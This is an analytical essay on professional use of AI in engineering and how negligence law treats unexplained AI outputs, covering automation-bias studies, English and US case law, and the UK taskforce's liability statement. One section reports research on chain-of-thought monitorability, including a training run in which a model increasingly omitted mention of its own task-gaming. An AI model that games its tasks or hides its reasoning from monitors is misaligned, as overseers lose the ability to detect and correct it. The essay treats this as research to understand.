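Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI design used 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278, which saves about 450 tonnes for the whole structure. Its estimated cost per kilowatt was also 8.1% lower.

They then submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which reviews ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the basic design and its stability, then about its strength and fatigue life, and finally about its moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The society granted Approval in Principle after some refinements. The system had logged every calculation, so the team could trace each figure the experts questioned to the step that produced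 it. This helped the team answer the experts without knowing what had happened inside the language model.

This is good evidence that an opaque model can produce a defensible design when conventional programs test each proposal. It is weaker evidence that the system's score predicts what human reviewers will accept. The system scores each candidate out of 100 and stops searching once one reaches 85. Yu and colleagues take the approval as proof that the score predicts acceptance, but they submitted only their best design, which scored 91. To test this, they would also have to submit some low-scoring designs and see whether the society rejected them.

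The approval covers only the concept. Yu and colleagues accept that breaking waves and some other extreme effects need physical tests, that the system only approximates fabrication limits, and that people still have to do the detailed design. They also say the method does not yet suit fields without mature solvers or standard certification routes, and that the engineer who submits a design should remain accountable for it.

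The solvers have the same weakness as the beam check. The system first turns the owner's written requirements and the sea conditions into a specification. If it gets the wave height wrong, the solvers will precisely calculate how the foundation performs in the wrong conditions. A solver can also be wrong when its inputs are right, as happened with Sleipner A.

### How well do people check AI output?

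A person usually decides whether to accept the result, however good the automated checks are. Walter P Moore, a US engineering firm, tested an AI model on the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam, which engineers take to qualify for a licence. According to ASCE, the model was about 70% accurate by March 2026, roughly what a graduate engineer might manage. Dan Reynolds, the firm's AI leader, expects better models to make review harder, because if a model were right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% would be harder to identify and correct.

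At that rate, a schedule of 200 connections would contain four errors. The exam result does not show whether Reynolds is right, because it measured the model and not the people reviewing its work, and models have improved a lot since March. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives his prediction some indirect support. In the experiment, 577 people had access to an AI tool for making diagrams that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. People presumably also check less carefully as errors become rare, but the experiment measured how much they used the tool, not how carefully they checked it.

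Other experiments measured automation bias directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could change their own. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. How often this happens must depend partly on how often the AI is wrong. Under time pressure, the experts did not give in more often, but their errors were larger.

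In another experiment, researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*, 2026). Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI had reported something that was not there, and 40% of those where it had missed something. They did not always act on the problems they spotted. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, only slightly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

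Even an engineer who looked at all 200 connections would have only about a 19% chance of catching both errors if the chance of recognising each one were 44%. An engineer would probably do better than 44%, because judging bolts is less subjective than judging teaching videos.

Training and motivation seem to affect how often people follow wrong AI recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. After adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI, it estimated that cadets would follow a wrong AI recommendation 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The effort needed to correct an error matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work.

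There is also reason to worry less about professionals. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker for experts doing their own kind of work, and all four studies that found no bias had tested such experts. An engineer whose licence is at risk has more in common with these experts than with the online workers, but an engineer on a deadline also has an incentive to finish quickly.

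Reviewers seem to have particular trouble noticing what is missing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak tested AI reviewers, but people also have to catch omissions, as the client did in NSPE's Case 24-2 after a human engineer overlooked missing safety features. Reviewers can guard against this with little effort by listing what the AI's work should contain before they open it.

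Litvak's result also suggests that a second AI model can be a useful check, because different models missed different errors. But the check is not independent, so when two models agree, they may both be right or may both have learned the same mistake. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes a student who doubted one model's answer and tried another, which "kept giving similar answers".

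Good checking also takes up the time of a firm's most skilled people. Bara (2026) argues in *HAIF* that firms adopt AI to save that time, but then need the same people to validate its output. As they do less of the work themselves, they may get worse at spotting errors in it. Bara offers a framework but no data. The concern is still plausible, especially for junior engineers who might never design a connection by hand.

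### Do explanations help reviewers?

Having an AI explain its answers often makes people more likely to miss its errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers about a document: the document alone, retrieved passages, and an explanation written by a language model. People given the explanation trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones, while people given the passages relied on it less.

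*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from medicine. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Explanations help when they make checking easier. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance if verifying the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this a design rule, that checking must take less effort than accepting the output uncritically. "The moment is 160 kNm, so the beam needs 582 cm³" is a helpful explanation because an engineer can test both numbers in a minute. "This section offers an efficient balance of strength and weight" may sound just as convincing, but it gives the engineer nothing to test.

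Knowing what the tool did can also show a reviewer where to look. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated analyses. They began by asking what the tool had done. When something looked wrong, they turned to whether the result made sense. This is a sensible way to find a faulty step, but it is less safe when every step looks reasonable, because the analyst may never test the result.

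Another remedy, which needs no explanation from the AI, is for people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Several experiments have found that this makes them rely less on bad advice, although it takes more effort. An engineer could estimate the bolts for the ten most critical connections before opening the schedule. This would take perhaps an hour, and any large difference between the estimates and the schedule would stand out.

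### Can a model explain itself?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text may not give engineers and analysts the explanation they lack of how the model reached its answer. It may leave out much of the model's work, and the reasoning it does include may not be what led to the answer.

The evidence on monitoring models' written reasoning has become less reassuring over the past year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence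 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Sizing a bolted joint might take an engineer less than 40 minutes, so a model like this could perhaps do the whole calculation without writing any of it down.

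AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also improves its ability to reason without writing. Training on the written reasoning itself can make it omit more. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a Google safety document about a small experimental run that trained a model this way. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the occasions when it gamed its task at the start of the run, and 36.4% by the end.

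Most of this research is about catching AI agents that misbehave. When a tool undersizes a joint by mistake, there is no deception, and its written reasoning may often be roughly accurate. But the engineer cannot tell from the text whether it is.

For many purposes, checking an output can replace explaining how the tool produced it. Suppose an AI tool writes that the bending moment is 160 kNm, that the beam therefore needs a section modulus of 582 cm³, and that it has chosen a section with 600 cm³. The tool might have picked that section because similar buildings use it, and added the calculation afterwards. The engineer can still check the calculation, and if it is right and complete, it justifies the beam even if it doesn't explain how the tool chose it.

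A US lender that refuses someone credit must give the applicant the real reasons, so it cannot use a model's explanation in this way.

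## When is relying on an unexplained output negligent?

Relying on an AI output that nobody can explain is negligent only if a reasonably competent member of the profession would not have relied on it in the same circumstances. Courts learn what competent professionals do mainly from other members of the profession. That works well for settled practices, such as calculating the strength of a bolted joint, but professionals have had little time to agree on how far to rely on AI.

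### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts take their test for professional negligence from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether it should have. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

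Courts use the same test for engineers. Designing Buildings' *199 Knightsbridge Development Ltd v WSP UK Ltd* describes a dispute in which the judge considered Bolam when assessing the engineering firm that designed a cold water system. The firm's contract required the skill of a consultant experienced in projects of similar size, scope and complexity. Under such a contract, a court would compare the engineer who sealed the steel schedule with engineers who design similar buildings, not with the best engineer in the country.

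Under *Bolam*, a careless profession could set its own standard. The House of Lords dealt with this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), in which a two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The Lords accepted the opinion that favoured the hospital, but held that judges need not accept every expert opinion that supports a defendant, though they expected rejections to be rare. According to isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a professional can be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible".

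In another English case, summarised by the property magazine Estates Gazette, a trial judge awarded £7,500 against a surveyor for failing to notice a crack. The appeal succeeded because courts should be slow to find professionals negligent without evidence from their own profession, and the expert witness was a structural engineer, not a surveyor. By the same reasoning, a computer scientist could explain to a court how an AI tool undersized two connections, but the court would normally want an engineer's opinion on whether relying on the tool was careless.

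The other ruling concerned an engineer and limits the Bolam test. The test probably does not apply if the mistake happened because neither the defendant nor others in the same position had foreseen a particular risk. Bolam protects professionals who choose one respectable practice over another, and they cannot have made such a choice about a risk nobody had noticed. In that situation, once the claimant has shown a case to answer, the engineer will usually have to show what they did and why.

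### Expert evidence in the United States

US courts also start from ordinary practice. ACEC (2014), which represents US engineering companies, explains that the injured person must show that the engineer was at fault. This usually means calling another engineer to describe what competent engineers do.

Professionals have an advantage over other defendants. A jury ordinarily decides for itself whether someone acted reasonably, but for doctors and lawyers "the profession sets the bar", according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. For design professionals, following codes or accepted practice is often sufficient even if safer technology was available, according to Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution*.

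The advantage of following custom may be shrinking in medicine. Epocrates' *A new legal standard for medical negligence* describes a rule that lets juries override customary practice when it falls short of modern standards. The rule is close to *Bolitho*, but it covers doctors, not engineers.

Where there is no custom yet, courts are likely to rely largely on guidance from professional bodies. An expert witness in North Carolina could point out that the state board tells engineers to be able to reproduce an AI output without AI. The board's guidelines do not decide a negligence claim, but an engineer who ignored them would need a good reason.

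### The UK taskforce's Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published in July 2026, is the fullest account of how negligence law applies to professionals who use AI. The taskforce is an industry-led group, backed by the Ministry of Justice, that promotes English law for technology businesses. Its chair is the Master of the Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. The barrister Matthew Lavy led the six drafters.

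The Statement has no legal force. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes the taskforce's own warning that the Statement "is not intended to be legal advice". But Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* cites the taskforce as saying that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Because there are so few rulings on AI, lawyers on both sides of a claim will probably quote the new Statement too.

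The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists three difficulties that follow from autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the outputs. If professionals were negligent whenever they relied on an output they could not explain, almost any professional use of AI under this definition would be negligent, and the taskforce clearly does not think so.

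Instead, it applies the ordinary duty of reasonable care and skill to AI as it would to any other tool. In paragraph 62, the taskforce explains that a court will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional should have done, and that the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports. The taskforce nevertheless identifies several likely failings. For the steel schedule, they might look like this:

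| Possible failing | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable tool | Using a general chatbot to size the connections |
| Poor due diligence | Buying a new vendor's tool without asking how anyone tested it |
| Too little understanding | Not knowing that the tool handles only standard joints |
| Too little testing | Never trying it on joints whose correct design the engineer already knows |
| Weak oversight | Sealing the schedule without checking it |
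| Poor security | Uploading the client's drawings to a service that does not keep them confidential |

The duty to understand the tool comes closest to requiring professionals to explain an output, but the explanation it requires is of how the tool works in general. Legal Futures quotes a statement that professionals must be able to "explain (at a minimum, in broad terms)" to clients how the AI works. Clyde & Co adds that a professional who does not understand the tool well enough will have trouble showing reasonable care. An engineer could meet the duty to explain by telling the client that the tool learned from past designs, that it is less reliable for unusual joints, and that the engineer recalculates every joint it proposes.

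The taskforce considers that professionals who exercise no oversight of AI output are likely to be negligent, and that professionals may have to look for errors and biases. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, says of his own profession that nobody should use AI work in the legal process "without human checking", but neither he nor the taskforce specifies how much checking is enough.

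According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the taskforce accepted in its January consultation draft that it is easy to tell professionals to monitor AI but harder for them to do it, partly because outputs are difficult to predict or explain. It expected courts to conclude in some cases that there is a limit to the monitoring one can reasonably expect, and in others that the professional should not have used AI at all.

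Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce's core conclusions barely changed after the consultation, so this is probably still its view. That view does little to help a professional predict how a court would rule, but it makes "nobody could have checked this" a risky defence, because the court may reply that this was a reason not to use the output. The draft also advised that transparency may be important but would not by itself excuse poor work, so telling the client about the AI doesn't remove the risk.

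### Negligence for not using AI

The taskforce also thinks professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more similar transactions than people could practically review one by one, and a solicitor who fails to tell a client that AI could help search a large volume of documents.

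Vos warned negligence lawyers in 2024 that professionals might be "damned if they do and damned if they don't", according to HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence* (2026), an article for engineers. The article cites a 2025 survey by Arup, a large engineering firm, in which 36% of architects, engineers and city planners used AI daily and over 80% used it at least weekly.

Those figures do not show that an engineer who designs connections without AI is careless, because someone who uses AI every day to summarise meetings counts as a daily user. Bolam also makes such a claim difficult, because the engineer needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion, which can be a minority. As long as some good firms still design connections without AI, the claimant would have to persuade the judge under Bolitho that those firms have no logical reason for doing so. A claimant could succeed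 with that argument against the radiologist if the system finds many more cancers at a modest cost.

A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce's suggestion surprised some readers, since one would expect the choice of tool to be left to the professional's judgment. The law firm infers that liability is likely only where the choice makes a major difference to the result, although it accepts that the taskforce's other examples involve smaller differences. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues for a different limit: doctors should have to use or rely on AI only if an institution has endorsed it and they have enough meaningful information to make their own judgment, so better statistics alone would not create a duty.

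Her view would spare professionals from being caught between a duty to use a tool and a duty to avoid tools they do not understand, but it could also let institutions delay good tools for years. Engineers can avoid the conflict more easily by designing the connections with conventional methods and then running an AI tool to look for mistakes. If the tool flags joint 143, the engineer recalculates it. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, and nobody has to trust the tool's reasoning. If such checks become cheap and routine, skipping them will be hard to defend.

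### The defence that the AI did it

Under English law, professionals cannot escape liability by blaming the AI, which has no legal personality. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, describe the taskforce's example of a barrister who uses AI to write submissions and leaves in the authorities it invented. The barrister has breached their duty of care, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Whittaker, one of the taskforce's experts, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses AI, though not for the AI itself.

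The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, sets a similar rule. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law does not make these defendants automatically liable. They may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant also still has to prove negligence in the usual way. An engineer sued over the failed connection in California could argue any of the following:

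- A competent engineer would have done the same checks.
- The missing check would not have caught the error anyway.
- The fabricator used the wrong bolts.
- The vendor knew about the fault and kept quiet.

What the engineer cannot argue is that the tool chose three bolts by itself and that the choice was therefore nobody's fault.

The barred argument may be hard to separate from the permitted evidence on foreseeability. A defendant could say that the AI behaved in a way no reasonable person would have expected, which is close to saying that it acted autonomously. Courts will probably have to distinguish "the AI decided this, so I am not responsible" from "nobody could reasonably have guarded against this kind of harm". The engineer would struggle to prove even the second, since an undersized joint is a foreseeable error.

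### Are invented answers foreseeable?

Some researchers have tried to show that AI fabrication is foreseeable from the way language models work. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple mathematical model of a language model writing a legal brief. The brief can contain four kinds of text: neutral facts, correct law, a difficult legal question, and false law. Each kind is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. At every step, the model takes a weighted average of the text so far and adds whichever kind scores highest against it.

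In Restrepo and colleagues' example, the prompt contains two pieces of fact and two pieces of the difficult question. The model first repeats the facts twice, then produces six pieces of correct law. False law then scores slightly higher than correct law (0.477 to 0.472), and the model starts inventing cases. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch, and warn that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may relax just before the fabrication starts.

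The model supports little of this, because the result depends heavily on the numbers Restrepo and colleagues chose. The vector for correct law is (0.8, 0, 0) and the one for false law is (0.9, 0.5, 0). Since 0.9 is larger than 0.8, false law scores higher than correct law once the model has written enough correct law. If the 0.9 were 0.7, this model would never fabricate anything. With the difficult question removed and only the two pieces of fact left in the prompt, the fabrication comes after two pieces of correct law instead of six, which is evidence against their claim that the question destabilises the output.

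They acknowledge that the model is a deliberate simplification and that their strongest legal conclusion rests on lawyers' existing duties. That conclusion is sound even without the physics, because courts have dealt with so many invented citations that a lawyer in 2026 can hardly claim to be surprised by one. The advice about spot checks is also good.

Because errors are foreseeable, professionals should guard against them, but foreseeability alone doesn't establish which precautions they should take. A hidden error in a loan-pricing model is just as foreseeable as an invented court case, but much harder to find.

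### Identical designs with different records

Two engineers who produce the same design could fare differently in court because they kept different records. Naser (2026) tests this idea with pairs of imaginary projects in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*.

Engineers on two projects use machine learning to help design identical connections. On one project, the engineer treats the algorithm as a preliminary sizing tool. The file contains hand calculations, conservative upper and lower bounds for effects too complex to calculate by hand, and a reason for every change to the algorithm's recommendations. It also records that the tool may be used only for certain grades of steel, standard connections and simple frames. Another competent engineer could reproduce the whole design without the algorithm.

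On the other project, the engineer enters the building's loads and geometry into a vendor's web portal and copies the results onto the drawings. The file contains screenshots, a few random spot checks, and the vendor's claim that the tool is 95% reliable, which could mean ten bad connections out of 200. It does not show how the engineer allowed for that error rate.

Naser argues that the well-documented project is a professional service, so a court would ask whether the engineer was negligent. He thinks the badly documented one could count as a defective product, which would expose the engineer to liability without proof of fault. He cites no case for this, and US law is mostly against him. In its widely used 1998 summary of product liability law, the American Law Institute states that services, even commercial ones, "are not products". In *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), the Minnesota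 Supreme Court declined to hold architects to a guarantee of good results. It reasoned that architects, engineers, doctors and lawyers work with too many uncertainties for the law to demand more than reasonable skill.

Courts have occasionally treated technical information as a product, as a federal appeals court did in *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) with a misleading chart that pilots used to land at Las Vegas. But the publisher had sold the chart to many pilots, whereas an engineer prepares a connection schedule for one building. The vendor's portal is more like the chart than the engineer's drawings are, because it gives every customer the same service. Poor records would not turn the engineer's work into a product, but they would be strong evidence of negligence and of plan stamping, which Naser also mentions and which is probably the greater danger.

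His second pair of projects concerns disclosure. Again the designs are identical, and this time both meet the building code. One engineer tells the owner and the building authority about the machine learning and its limits. The other mentions only "advanced analysis methods". Eighteen months after people move in, the owner turns part of the building into high-density storage, a moderate wind makes the building move, and some partitions crack. The structure is safe, but the owner complains that nobody disclosed the method's limitations.

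Under Naser's test, information is material if a reasonable owner or authority would change their decisions after learning it. He concludes that the use of machine learning is material because it could affect monitoring, later alterations and insurance. This conclusion seems too broad for his own example. If the engineer checked the final design by conventional methods, the building is as strong as if a person had chosen the first sizes. Before filling a floor with heavy shelving, the owner needed to know how much weight the floor was designed to carry, and knowing how the engineer arrived at the first draft would not have helped.

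Disclosure matters more if some of the tool's work went unchecked. Suppose the engineer had relied on the tool's prediction of how far the building would sway, without checking it. The owner would have a good reason to want to know, and could argue that, if told, they would have monitored the building or restricted the load. The taskforce similarly says that a failure to be transparent about AI *may* be a breach of duty.

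### Three ways to check 200 connections

The invented engineer's position depends largely on what happened between receiving the schedule and sealing it.

At one extreme, the engineer glances at the schedule and seals it, which is almost certainly negligent. A responsible body of engineers would be very unlikely to defend this, and even if many busy firms did the same, a judge could still reject the practice as illogical. A simple strength calculation would have shown that the failed joint was too weak, so the engineer could not plausibly claim that checking would have made no difference.

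Negligence is much harder to decide if the engineer picks 20 connections at random, recalculates them properly and finds nothing wrong. The engineer might find an expert to testify that good firms review a junior colleague's calculations by sampling. The claimant's expert would answer that such a small sample would probably miss both bad connections.

The cost of a better check also matters. JOLT Digest, the online digest of a Harvard law journal, applies a US formula named after the judge Learned Hand to human oversight of AI. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If recalculating every connection with a conventional program would cost $5,000 and a failure would cost $2 million, the recalculation is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1 in 400. This calculation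 leaves out the worker's injuries, which would strengthen the case for recalculating.

An English judge could therefore reasonably find the sampling negligent under Bolitho, even if some experts supported it. The engineer would probably have a better chance of avoiding liability in a US state where accepted practice sets the standard, if there was enough evidence that sampling AI designs was accepted practice.

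The result of the sample can change whether relying on the unchecked connections is negligent. If one of the 20 connections had failed, the best estimate would be that 5% of the schedule was bad, or about ten connections. An engineer who corrected that one and sealed the rest would be ignoring a warning, much as the Hartford engineers did when their roof sagged twice as far as predicted.

The most careful engineer works out the loads independently, recalculates all 200 connections with a conventional program, and examines the special ones by hand. This engineer has very probably met the standard of care, even without knowing how the AI tool chose the bolts.

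### A careful engineer who is still wrong

The careful engineer could still miss the two bad connections. For instance, the published strength formula in the checking program might be wrong for one unusual joint shape, and every competent engineer might have trusted the formula.

In that case the worker's negligence claim against the engineer should fail. *Garry Winter's case notes* point out that a designer is not necessarily negligent because part of a building fails. Following the practice of a reasonable body of other designers is good evidence of reasonable care. But reasonable care does not protect a designer who has promised that the building will be fit for its purpose. The wind-farm contractor was careful and still owed €26 million for roughly this reason.

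Winter was commenting on *Co-operative Group v John Allen Associates* (2010), in which a supermarket's floor had sunk. The engineers had relied on a specialist firm's method of strengthening the ground, and the court held that professionals can meet their duty by relying on a specialist if doing so is reasonable. The court considered whether the specialist was appropriate and whether the client might have a claim against the specialist if the advice was wrong.

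For most AI tools, an engineer has only a weak argument that using the tool is equivalent to consulting a specialist. A specialist firm owes professional duties of its own and can answer questions about its advice, whereas an AI vendor's licence may limit the vendor's liability to the price of the software. The argument would be stronger if the vendor had its own engineers review each design and accepted responsibility for it, but then the engineer would be relying on those people more than on the AI.

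The law protects engineers less if the AI fails in a way that they had not thought of. Suppose the schedule is correct and the engineer has checked every line, but the tool also sends a separate file to the fabricator's cutting machines, and that file has fewer bolt holes than the schedule at two joints. No engineer has heard of this happening, so there is no accepted practice on whether to compare the files. Under the ruling that limits Bolam, the court would probably decide for itself whether a reasonable engineer should have foreseen the problem, and the engineer would have to show what they did and why.

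Good records would be very valuable at that point. Clyde & Co advises doctors who use chatbots to write down why they chose the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. An engineer could keep a similar note for each important decision. Professionals can write these notes without knowing how the tool reached its answer, because the notes record their own reasoning. The defence would stop working once engineers had read about two or three such failures, because not comparing the files would then itself be careless.

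HSF Kramer explains that under English law, the person who suffers a loss generally bears it if nobody was negligent and nobody had promised a result. An injured person may then have to claim against the tool's developer or supplier, though Clyde & Co warns that such claims have their own difficulties.

The loan-pricing model is a harder case, because even careful testing may give the analyst little assurance that it is sound. If the lender had hired the analyst from an outside firm and then sued that firm, the dispute might be more about the decision to use the model than about the tests. If a simple scoring formula would have predicted defaults almost as well, the analyst would have trouble justifying a model that nobody could inspect. The decision would be easier to defend if the model had been much more accurate than the formula in testing and the analyst had advised the lender to price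 only a few hundred loans with it until the first results came in.

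## How can fault be proved when nobody can explain the error?

A claimant in negligence must prove each part of the case, usually by showing that it is more likely true than not. Two of those parts are easy to confuse when an AI tool is involved. The claimant must show what was wrong with the work, or with how somebody produced it, and that this caused the harm. How much harder an opaque model makes this to prove depends on whom the claimant is suing.

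### A weak joint and a faulty tool

Suppose the failed joint in the steel schedule needed four bolts and had three. An investigator can count the bolts, work out the load, repeat the design calculation and examine how the broken steel gave way. These checks establish that the joint was too weak and that this caused the collapse. The worker then has to show that a competent engineer would have done the same calculation before sealing the schedule, but doesn't have to show why the tool chose three bolts.

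A negligence claim against the tool's vendor is harder. Even a careful vendor's tool will undersize a joint now and then, so the wrong number does not prove carelessness. The worker has to identify something the vendor should have done, such as testing the tool on joints of this shape. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to focus on the data developers gave a system and the tests they ran on its outputs, according to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026). Documents and witnesses can establish those facts without anyone looking inside the model.

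But the worker must also show that the missing test would have prevented this particular output, and that depends on how the model produced it. The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* (2022) to address this difficulty, because it thought it could be close to impossible for an injured person to prove that a specific input had caused a specific output. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

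The loan-pricing model's opacity makes it hard to show even that the work was wrong. Suppose a lender sues the outside firm that built the model because 400 of 10,000 borrowers defaulted and the model had predicted 200. The firm can answer that the model was sound and the economy got worse, and the lender has no physical evidence, such as broken steel, to examine.

### What would have happened otherwise?

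To prove causation, a claimant must normally pass the "but for" test. The court asks whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had behaved properly and everything else had stayed the same. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers this test generally flexible enough for AI.

For an engineer who sealed the schedule without checking anything, the answer depends on what check a competent engineer would have made. If that check meant recalculating all 200 connections, the engineer would almost certainly have found the weak one. If the court accepted a random sample of 20 as enough, the sample would have had only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two bad joints. Even if finding one would have led the engineer to recheck everything, the collapse would probably have happened anyway,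 so the engineer would defeat the negligence claim despite having checked nothing. The required sample would need at least 59 connections for the chance of finding a bad one to exceed 50%.

In a claim against the vendor, experts may be able to test whether more care would have prevented the error. A&O Shearman notes that simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails could help prove causation. For example, an expert might run the tool 100 times on the failed joint and get too few bolts in eight runs. If a properly tested version makes the same mistake in only two of 100 runs, proper testing would have prevented about three-quarters of the errors. That arguably shows that the vendor's carelessness probably caused the error, although a judge may hesitate to decide one accident on statistics.

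The lender could also run an experiment. In the earlier example, the model relied on how often the collections department had called each borrower, which was always zero for new applicants. An expert could take 10,000 old loans, of which 400 defaulted, and set the number of calls to zero in every record. If the model's prediction drops from 400 defaults to 200, the expert has reproduced the error. This would also undermine the firm's argument about the economy, because the old loans had been repaid or had defaulted before the economy got worse. However, the expert can run this test only if someone already suspects that the collections calls caused the error.

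Freshfields quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Vendors might argue that the system's own choice breaks the chain between their carelessness and the harm. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate. In its response to the draft, APIL, which represents lawyers for injured people, warned that injured people could be left without redress if a system's own learning did break the chain.

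### When several things could have caused the error

Sometimes no experiment can show what caused an error. The tool's mistake might have come from the vendor's training data, the underlying language model, a recent update, a badly converted file or the engineer's prompt. Proving that the vendor was careless about one of these is not enough in English law. Deka Chambers' *Indivisible Injury and the Material Contribution Test* (2023) describes *Wilsher*, in which hospital staff gave a premature baby too much oxygen and the baby developed an eye disease. The oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords refused to treat the hospital's carelessness as evidence that the oxygen had caused the disease, or to make the hospital prove that it hadn't.

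The taskforce discusses two ways around the "but for" test. One is "material contribution to damage". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it applies when several parties breached their duties and contributed to a single harm, but no individual contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mandagere adds that the harm must have been impossible without their combined actions.

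In *New tech old law part 2*, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. As described, the example may not need a special rule. If neither plant could have crossed the threshold alone, removing either one's waste would have prevented the harm, so both are causes under the ordinary test.

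The material contribution rule is needed when more people were at fault than it took to cause the harm. Suppose three consultants each use an AI tool to add up the weight of equipment above a column, and each carelessly misses that the tool has left out 20 kips. The column has only 30 kips to spare. Any two of the errors would overload it, so each consultant can truthfully say that it would have collapsed without their own mistake. If the court applies the rule, all three can be liable.

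An English court might not apply this rule to a collapse. Mills & Reeve describes a line of cases that limits the rule to divisible injuries, such as hearing loss, which get worse with more exposure, and a collapse is not divisible in this way. But the Supreme Court has recently endorsed the rule more generally, according to Mishcon de Reya, and the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI. The rule is not needed for the steel schedule in any case. There would have been no weak joint without the tool's error, and the joint would not have been built if the engineer had checked it, so both failures pass the ordinary test for causation.

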